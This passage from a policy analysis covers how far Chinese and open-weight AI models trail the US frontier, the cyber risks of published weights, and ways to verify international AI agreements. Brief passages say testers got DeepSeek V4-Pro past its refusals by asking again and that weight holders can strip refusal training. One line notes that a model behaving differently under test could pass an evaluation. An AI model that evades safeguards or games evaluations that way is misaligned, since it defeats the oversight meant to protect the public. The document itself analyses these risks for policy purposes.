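| Three-quarters | 16 months | 32 months |

The leader can now give up eight months of progress before the follower catches up. A follower that depended entirely on the leader would never catch up.

Nobody knows how much Chinese developers gain by following American ones closely, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not do so. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Besides using distillation, Chinese developers can reuse efficiency improvements that American laboratories have proven, buy the same specialised training data more cheaply, read researchers' blog posts and benefit from stolen secrets. Some of this would still help them for a while after the Americans slowed down, so Chinese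 progress might take months to slow.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing or on automated AI research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing as the last, so a developer can give up a large share of its computing and fall back relatively little. If each step took three times as much, losing half its computing would set a developer back by about 0.6 of a step.

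Holding finished models back for longer testing might reduce the American lead even less. If learning from released American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American developers delay their releases by six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap may not change. The gap would look smaller to the public because the newest American models would still be in testing. The delay would protect people from a release that goes wrong, but it wouldn't prevent accidents inside the laboratory, where capabilities would grow as fast as before.

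American politicians say the copying is extensive. A joint report on Chinese AI models, published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. The report comes from politicians who want tougher measures against China. Part of its evidence may also be in a classified annex, in which case readers without access cannot fully check the finding.

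Several leading Chinese laboratories deny the copying charge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Amodei's wider call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. The passage, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, does not address the copying claim. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence offers a more flattering explanation of China's progress, crediting growing expertise and skill at getting the most out of the available hardware, as Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports.

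The allegation is in tension with the fear that usually accompanies it. If Chinese progress rests mainly on American models, slowing American development would slow China's too, and the United States can be more cautious than Amodei's limit suggests. The limit is closer to the truth if Chinese developers have done most of the work themselves. Stopping distillation would widen the American lead, but it would also make China's pace less dependent on America's.

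### What the measurements show

Several groups have tried to measure the lag. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the best models overall, and its *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate for cyber skills. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published cyber results in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The engineer Sebastian Raschka keeps a running comparison, which HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises in Japanese.

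| Source | What it covers | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months; 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Released June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, via HeadTopics | Major open-weight models, one general index | May 2024 to December 2026 | Mostly 2 to 6 months at release |

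Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. For each day of its study, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled data and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This threshold is lenient towards open models, and the lag rises to six months if the open model's central estimate has to be higher.

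The true gap may be larger still. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to public ones, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Those unreleased models still count towards the lead Amodei has in mind. Epoch's study also compares open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, puts the lag of China's best models at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

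UK AISI tested open models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the institute's 32-step simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it came out. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, such as biology, and says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it didn't optimise its set-up for them.

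A single figure for the gap can hide large differences between tasks. In July 2026 the two governments' institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the whole simulated attack in one attempt out of ten. UK AISI had reported the first complete runs by a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, three months earlier, but by July the best American models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, those models reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

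The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this shortfall. That is plausible, since a distilled model learns from another model's answers, and the public versions of American models have safeguards against giving this kind of answer. The test doesn't show how Moonshot trained its model.

The gap between Chinese and American models is better measured in months than in percentage differences between benchmark scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3%, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. On the Artificial Analysis index a few months later, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%. The two percentages differ largely because they come from different tests. When most good models already score highly on a test, the last few points may represent a lot of progress.

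The lag also grows between open-weight releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the closed model it matched on Raschka's index. By 3 December 2026 that closed model was 93 days old, Anthropic had released a better one, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. Tom's Hardware reports a projection that the lag of Chinese models could reach nine months as the United States closes loopholes in chip rental and American developers make distillation harder. Most of the measurements from 2026 fall between four and seven months, and anyone planning a slowdown or a defence would be wise to assume a lag closer to four.

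### How large a lead is enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at GovAI, objects that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. In Washington, she heard several people argue that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably, but none of them had a clear answer when she asked how far. She infers from American policy that the answer is always "the larger, the better", which would mean that the need to get ahead first could be used indefinitely to argue against regulating the speed of AI.

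David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". He sees the short lead as a reason not to lose any of it, whereas Amodei would use those months for safety.

Qian thinks people discount the measured gap because they credit China with advantages that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack. China's supposed wealth of data also helps less than it seems. Developers in both countries start by training on much the same internet data, most of it Western, and recent gains have come increasingly from specialised data that China's young industry is less able to supply.

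Qian's evidence on talent is weaker. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. This is good evidence against a mass return, but it leaves out researchers who never went abroad. 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that a growing share stay there to work. Still, she is probably right that this trend could not change who is ahead at the frontier during a slowdown of a few months.

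The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes the related complaint that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These aims are compatible if the country widens its lead by hindering the follower and then uses the extra months to slow down. Qian objects that it may never use them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits and pacing, while insisting that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

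A government could answer Qian by deciding in advance how much of its lead to keep. If it chose always to stay three months ahead, a seven-month lead would leave four months to use for safety. Whether it should keep three months or six depends on how much harm it expects if the rival catches up, and on how far it trusts the measurements. Published estimates of the lead range from two months to nine, so an opponent of any slowdown can always cite the smallest.

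### What happens when an outsider publishes its model

GLM-5.2 shows how an open release undoes restrictions on other models. In February 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only through services that it or its partners controlled, which could filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. In June Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which had similar skill at short cyber tasks. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run GLM-5.2 without Z.ai seeing what they did.

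Filters and monitoring work only while the developer controls access, and UK AISI notes that people who have the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The institute's testers hardly needed to do this, because DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally and complied after they asked again a few times, and Kimi K3 attempted the attacks despite its safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with.

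Z.ai cannot recall the copies either, and people who want the dangerous version will keep it even if Z.ai publishes a safer one. Anthropic's safeguards on Opus 4.6 still stop careless or casual misuse, but a determined attacker can now get the skills that the two models share from Z.ai's model. The safeguards therefore delayed that attacker by about four months.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) goes too far in concluding that limits on who may use the strongest closed models have lost their point. Tests of Kimi K3 a month later found a large gap in writing exploits, so restrictions on the newest models were still keeping something from attackers. Restrictions protect the most recent few months of progress, even as the frontier advances, but they cannot keep any particular capability out of reach for good.

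### What the delay is worth

UK AISI calls the lag preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses in their own systems and repair them before attackers have tools of similar strength. This works only if defenders have that access, so a standard that kept a new model from everybody would waste the time unless it also slowed the copying.

A few months are enough only if defenders can act in that time. If an open model arrives after four months and a hospital needs six months to update its systems, the hospital is exposed for two months. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated within months. According to CyberScoop, the agencies named old equipment, slow repairs, unnecessary internet connections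 and weak control over who can log in as weaknesses that AI would exploit.

Fixing a flaw in open-source software can help attackers, because the fix is often public before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. So defenders who use their head start to find flaws also need to deliver the fixes quickly.

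Hardware adds some further delay. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each. That is enough to fill 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. A petty criminal cannot run the model at home, but he can pay a company to host it at a low price. UK AISI estimates that a full attempt at the simulated attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models. A responsible host could watch for misuse, which the developer cannot do with copies on private machines. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

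Open models also help defenders. Organisations can run them on their own machines without sending out confidential data, and can keep using them if a supplier changes its terms. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Each point seems right for some organisations. A software company with skilled engineers may gain more from an open model than it loses, while a small hospital is exposed to attacks that use these models but has no staff to run one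 for defence.

A serious incident could also change policy in Beijing. Chinese banks and hospitals are as exposed to a published model as foreign ones, and the government could tell developers to stop releasing weights above some level of capability. Companies already know how to sell access instead. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, is available only through an online service, according to Epoch's data. But the House Homeland Security Committee describes open release as a deliberate, state-funded Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, says that the most advanced capabilities should be open to as many people as possible. Adopters would be rash to count on a change of policy, and it would come too late for the models already released.

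### Open models from adopters

American and European developers, including OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral AI, also publish weights. Most of their open models in Epoch's data have been less capable than the leading Chinese ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 on Epoch's index in August 2025, a few days after an Alibaba model scored 145.8. But on Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed the frontier by 71 days at release, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek's R1. Meta has since published Muse Spark Open.

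OpenAI and Google are among these companies and have signed the EU code in full, so signing it doesn't mean that a developer keeps its weights private. American policy may lead to more open releases. The House Homeland Security Committee wants the United States to build its own competitive open-weight models so that businesses do not have to rely on Chinese ones. But a criminal can misuse an American open model just as easily as a Chinese one. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing cyber risks does not appear to cover open models so far.

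Adopters could close part of this gap by agreeing on tests that a model must pass before they publish its weights. The tests would have to be run without the model's safeguards, since users can remove them. The rule would not affect Chinese releases, and it would delay a capability from becoming public only when an adopter would otherwise have published it first.

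## How compliance and secret development can be checked

Developers who agree to test models before publishing them, or to slow down together, will want to know whether the others are doing the same. Finding out involves confirming that participants' declarations are true and detecting activity that participants hide or that outsiders don't declare.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions, for work that occupies thousands of AI chips over several months. Inspectors need to establish whether the developer did the computing it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether anyone used the declared data centres for something else, and whether anyone has an undeclared data centre. A developer or state that wants to cheat needs to find a gap in only one of these checks. If, for example, inspectors would catch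 a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, the cheat will build the hidden data centre, and the scheme will have only a 20% chance of catching it.

Most proposals are for checking declared activity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) studies three goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and showing that a model's evaluation results are genuine. The last two start from chips or models that inspectors already know about. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives three examples of claims to check: that certain chips only run finished models, that the model on them has passed agreed evaluations, and that training follows agreed code and data. Inspectors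 can check these claims only if someone shows them the chips, and a developer or state outside the agreement has no reason to do so.

### One claim, from declaration to finding

Suppose participants promise not to carry out any training run above 10^25 operations without an agreed evaluation. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a similar agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further and propose a coalition, led by the same two countries, that would limit the size of training runs.

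Before it starts, the developer tells a jointly run technical office which chips it will use, how much computation it plans and when the evaluation will take place. Owners of AI chips separately declare how many they have and where. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that such self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and records the data it used in between. It keeps these files but sends the office a digital fingerprint of each, so that it cannot alter them later without the office noticing.

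The office then picks some intervals at random and repeats those parts of the training on computers that both sides have secured. If each result is close to the next saved copy, the developer probably did the work as declared. With 50 repeats, the chance of including at least one faked interval is 92% if the developer faked 5% of them, and about 40% if it faked 1%. Large computations on many chips vary slightly from one run to the next, so the office has to accept small differences, and a skilled cheat can hide within them. Finally, the office uses the fingerprint to confirm that the finished model is the one that came out of the training, and evaluates it, though a model that behaves differently when tested could still pass.

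This confirms only the run that the developer declared. To rule out a second, undeclared run on the same chips, the office has to account for the chips' time. A data centre with 20,000 chips has 43.2 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 16% of the total. If declared work accounts for 95% of the chips' time, the remaining 5% is too little for a forbidden run. But four such data centres, each with 5% unaccounted for, would together have enough. Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to spread training over several sites in this way, and think inspectors may have to watch even relatively small data centres.

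If the office finds a discrepancy, it may have an innocent explanation. For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and finally a demand that the data centre pause. If a participant refuses to cooperate, the others can treat the refusal as a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. These steps take time, and Daley cautions that a system gives no warning if it discovers a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

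### People, proofs and infrastructure

In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a report by Chinese and Western researchers on how the US and China could check each other's claims. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Other researchers have described methods of each type in detail.

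Oversight depends on people such as inspectors, auditors and employees who report violations. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Escorts and limits on what inspectors may take away would protect the host's secrets. But inspectors can learn less from a data centre than from a nuclear plant. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* notes that nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, whereas computations leave no physical traces. An inspector looking at a rack of chips cannot tell whether they are training a model or running one for customers.

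Proof-based methods use mathematics to show that a claim is true without revealing the private information behind it. Lawfare explains that one side can run agreed code on its private data and convince the other that the result is genuine while revealing only the result. The idea also has support in China. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, says that modern cryptography can already do this without revealing a model's weights or data. However, a full mathematical proof takes far more computing than the computation it verifies, which makes it impractical for a frontier training run. Repeating random parts of the training takes less computing but provides weaker evidence. A proof about one model also cannot show that the developer has no others.

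Infrastructure-based methods draw evidence from chips, cables and buildings. A chip could show roughly where it is by replying to a signal from a server at a known place. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This reveals little else about the chip, but someone who extracts its secret key can send the reply from another machine. Another method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link is enough to send text to users but not for the chips to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables to check this, but they would not need access to the code.

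### Six layers

Baker and colleagues divide the methods into six "layers". Each could in principle be enough on its own to answer all four of their questions, so a cheat who defeats one layer would still have to defeat the others.

| Layer | What inspectors learn | What stays confidential | Readiness | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code and data a chip ran, from records the chip signs | Models and data, if only test results leave the chip | Limited versions exist, probably not secure against states | Attackers find flaws that owners can't repair |
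| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips | The data, if jointly secured computers analyse it | Small pilots | A tap contains hidden spying functions, or the traffic disguises the real work |
| Power and other physical sensors | How hard the chips are working | Code and data, except in parts that the inspectors repeat | Needs more research | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
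| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Anything outside a narrow, non-public report | Nearly ready | Few people know, and they stay loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Subjects the parties exclude in advance | Nearly ready | People lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Whatever agents, intercepts and hacking reveal | Nothing is guaranteed | In use | Agencies miss the violation or can't share their evidence |

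Security features in chips would be the most direct way to check compliance, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them in a trial of confidential evaluations with Anthropic. But they have a poor record against determined attackers. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these features in 2024. Owners often can't fix such flaws without replacing the chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

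Taps and sensors avoid this problem because they are separate devices that both sides can inspect before installation. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computations on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies would benefit if governments adopted such systems. A few racks are also far smaller than a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

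The verification layers that rely on personnel work better when more people have to keep the secret. If a hidden project involves 200 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may need to know about such a project.

Forecasts of when the technical layers will be ready vary. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that the vast majority of methods needed years of development. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, gives a somewhat more hopeful forecast, that countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Political arrangements are even less advanced. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*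 (2026) reports that even a mechanism for the United States and China to notify each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working in mid-November.

### Guarantees in the hardware

Some researchers want hardware that can prevent violations as well as detect them. Their main design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a second processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that reacts to tampering. The processor can compare the chip's memory contents with the declared work and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. In stricter versions, it blocks work that breaks the rules. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

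Neither the United States nor China would trust a processor that the other had made. In *Part III* of a series on these guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest using two processors, one from each side, and locking the device whenever their outputs differ. A secret weakness in one processor would then be useless to an attacker unless the other had it too. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors. They propose nesting several enclosures made by different countries, but admit that protection against physical tampering is a less established science than cryptography.

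Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they closely examine one in every 1,000 finished devices, and someone has slipped in 1,000 compromised ones, they have a 63% chance of examining at least one compromised device. With 5,000 compromised devices, the chance exceeds 99%. Those odds would worry a government planning a secret training run, which needs thousands of chips, but would hardly worry a thief, who may need only one compromised device to extract a finished model and would face a one in 1,000 chance of having it examined.

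Hardware that can block forbidden work also gives power to whoever sets the rules. Governments might reasonably fear that a rival would use it to shut down their data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. That would make abuse harder, but it could also let a cheat's allies block a response.

### Adding up weak checks

Imperfect checks can be effective together. If each of five independent checks catches a violation 30% of the time, all five miss it with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%, so at least one catches it about 83% of the time.

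This calculation fails if the checks all miss the same violations. Suppose all five rely on a list of chips supplied by the inspected country, and 40% of violations use chips missing from that list, so no check catches them. Each check still has an overall detection rate of 30% if it catches half of the remaining violations. The chance that at least one check succeeds is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^5), or 58%.

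| | Five checks | Ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83% | 97% |
| Shared blind spot in 40% of violations | 58% | 60% |

Doubling the number of checks barely helps in the second row, because none of them can detect chips missing from the list. The 40% figure is generous, since a cheat who knows about the blind spot will use it every time. A sixth check that doesn't rely on the list, such as a whistleblower programme, would help more than five extra checks that do.

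All five checks must also cover the same kind of violation. If three of them apply to declared data centres and two are designed to find hidden ones, the chance of catching a hidden one is only 51%.

More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose each of the five has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. At least one will then do so in 23% of reviews. An office that reviews 100 data centres four times a year would have about 90 false alarms annually. If there were one real violation that year, any given alarm would have less than a 1% chance of being the real one. Acting only when at least two checks raise an alarm would cut the false alarms to about nine a year, but the office would then catch the real violation only 47% of the time. This is a good reason to respond to a single alarm with questions and to make accusations only when there are several kinds of evidence.

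Technical experts can estimate these rates, but they can't say which combination a government should accept. Daley gives the example of the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, though neither number came from the science. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

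Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, and thinks better monitoring could make it worse. Inspectors who study power use and chip records to find forbidden training may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computers and which sites are used for military work. A country that fears this restricts what inspectors can see. Opponents of the agreement then use the added doubt about compliance to demand more access, which makes the country more fearful. Daley recommends that inspected countries be able to check exactly what inspectors collect and keep, and that the two sides test the methods together before negotiating. He doesn't claim this would end the problem, and it is still conjecture that any system could separate evidence of compliance from other secrets against a determined state.

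### Whether early detection makes an agreement stable

An agreement can hold without a court or a police force if each side would notice cheating quickly and stop complying too. Suppose the two rivals play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier once a month for two years. Each gets 3 points a month while both comply. If one cheats secretly, it gets 4 a month until the other notices and stops complying, and from then on both get 1. The cheater gains 1 point for each month before the response and loses 2 for each month after it. Over 24 months, cheating leaves it better off only if the other side takes more than 16 months to respond. If the other side responds after three months, the cheater gains 3 points and loses 42.

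The result depends on the assumption that a few months of cheating bring only a few months' worth of gains. Supporters of racing would dispute this because they think the winner may dominate permanently. If a secret project could secure that dominance in four months, a response in the sixth month would come too late.

Deterrence then depends on the chance of catching a cheater before it finishes. If that chance is 83%, cheating is worthwhile only if winning is worth about five times what the cheater would lose by being caught. If a shared blind spot reduces the chance to 58%, winning needs to be worth only 1.4 times that loss. A government that expects permanent dominance would probably value winning far above either figure, so detection alone would not deter it.

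Daley sees a similar limit for a different reason. He thinks rivals could agree to warn each other about large training runs if neither expects a small lead to last. A country that expects its lead to be decisive has no reason to join, because the warning would help its rival catch up. President Trump took a similar view after meeting Xi in September 2026, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above most of the measurements.

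Fast detection is therefore most useful to rivals who expect to stay close to each other, and it has to happen during training. Daley calls for continuous evidence from the chips and a rapid procedure for challenging anything suspicious. A training run that occupies thousands of chips for months leaves time for this, but there would be much less if AI began to speed up AI research.

### What others can learn about an outsider

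An outsider sends no declarations and admits no inspectors, but it still has to obtain chips. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so sales and shipping records give some idea of how many a country has. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Tracking requires a capable agency, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that in July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security was struggling to carry out even its existing checks, with a small budget and outdated technology. Export records also miss smuggled chips and any the outsider makes itself.

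Even a good count of chips shows only what an outsider could do with them. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, enough for either one training run at thirty times the EU's threshold or many harmless tasks.

A data centre with 10,000 chips of the H100's generation also needs about 14 megawatts of electricity, including power for cooling and other equipment. A factory or an ordinary data centre might use as much, but a site with ten times as many chips is harder to disguise. Satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment but cannot show what it computes, so Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers.

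Job advertisements, research papers and the movement of well-known researchers suggest what a laboratory is working on, and intelligence agencies can recruit people inside it. Any model that the outsider releases is also evidence. The British and American testing institutes examined Chinese models without needing Beijing to join an agreement, and anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model. But a released model shows what the outsider could do some months ago. It provides little evidence of how the outsider trained it, and none about models that the outsider keeps for its own use.

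Even an excellent count of chips would miss some developments. As training methods improve, a forbidden training run needs fewer chips and becomes easier to hide. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification can hold any capability back indefinitely. They think governments can use it to monitor frontier AI, understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

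Small training runs are also hard to detect. A developer may need few chips to remove a model's safeguards or train it for a narrow dangerous task, and inspectors could find such work only by intruding on a huge number of ordinary computers.

An outsider with few chips of its own can rent them abroad and divide the work among several companies, so that each sees an ordinary customer. The states that host the data centres can catch some of this without the outsider's consent if they require cloud companies to identify large customers and report suspicious work. Baker and colleagues add that a company or government that fails to report a violation on its own premises would come under suspicion itself. But a single large host country outside the arrangement could rent the outsider the chips instead.

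### Missiles and microbes

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, shows how thoroughly rivals can check each other's compliance when both consent. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared its missiles and where it kept them. Inspectors from the other side counted them, watched their destruction and returned at short notice to look for any that remained. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

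The inspectors also had to distinguish permitted missiles from forbidden ones that looked similar. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. American inspectors stayed at the factory gate for 13 years and could X-ray departing containers to check which missile was inside. Network taps in a data centre would do a similar job, but a chip, unlike a missile, can switch from permitted to forbidden work in seconds.

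Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, but the missile ban remained in force. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it under Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines and vaccines. Compliance was hard to verify because, as Daley notes, a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Later negotiations on inspections failed over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

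In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons programme but couldn't prove it, and some independent scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The decisive evidence came from an insider, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes and described the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Tens of thousands of people had worked on the programme, yet it stayed hidden for well over a decade. A secret AI training run would involve far fewer people and could be over in months.

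## How outsiders can be induced or forced to join

Verification can reveal that a member has broken a standard, but the member will care only if breaking it has serious consequences. Developers and states that never accepted the standard also need a reason to adopt it.

A member complies if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. With a gain of 3 and a penalty of 10, the chance of detection must be above 30%. If inspectors would find a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, the penalty must exceed 15 for the same gain.

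A developer or state joins if the benefits of membership plus the penalties on outsiders exceed the burden of compliance. If that burden is 5, and the benefits and penalties are worth 2 each, it stays out. Members can change that by raising either one by more than 1. But a penalty counts toward the total only if joining would end it. Even a severe embargo gives outsiders no reason to join if members would keep it in place anyway.

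Large penalties can help make up for weak detection, but they also put honest members at risk. Suppose inspectors wrongly penalise an honest member 4% of the time. The chance of catching a cheat then has to be 4 percentage points higher to deter cheating equally well, because honesty no longer guarantees that a member will escape punishment. The risk of a wrongful penalty also adds to the cost of joining. The table assumes that the gain from cheating is 3, compliance costs 5, and membership benefits and penalties on outsiders are worth 6 together.

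| Penalty for cheating | Detection needed | Expected wrongful penalty | Total cost of joining | Does the party join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 0.4 | 5.4 | Yes |
| 20 | 19% | 0.8 | 5.8 | Yes |
| 40 | 11.5% | 1.6 | 6.6 | No |

With a penalty of 40, inspectors need to catch only about one cheat in nine, but the party would rather stay outside. Appeals and a chance to explain before any penalty therefore help with recruitment as well as fairness.

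### Access to a market

The EU can penalise any developer that wants European customers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can now fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The European Commission's power to exclude a model from the EU market is a more serious threat than its power to impose fines. Suppose a company has a turnover of €40 billion, a quarter of it from the EU, and can be fined at most €1.2 billion. If skipping a required evaluation would save it €200 million, the fine deters it once the chance of detection is above 17%. If skipping the evaluation would win it a lead worth €2 billion, the fine is too small even if detection is certain. An order that cost it a year of European sales, worth €10 billion, would still deter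 it if the chance of detection were above 20%. However, the power to exclude a model is too new for anyone to know how readily the Commission will use it.

European rules can also change what a company does elsewhere, because it is often cheaper to make one product for the whole world. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. With AI, the effect depends on what the rule covers. A company can add a filter or a label for European users alone, but protecting a model's weights from theft or testing the model for dangerous capabilities benefits people everywhere, since the same weights usually serve every region.

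A seller can also leave a market rather than comply with its rules. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A company will do this when complying costs more than its European business is worth, so the EU can't raise its demands indefinitely.

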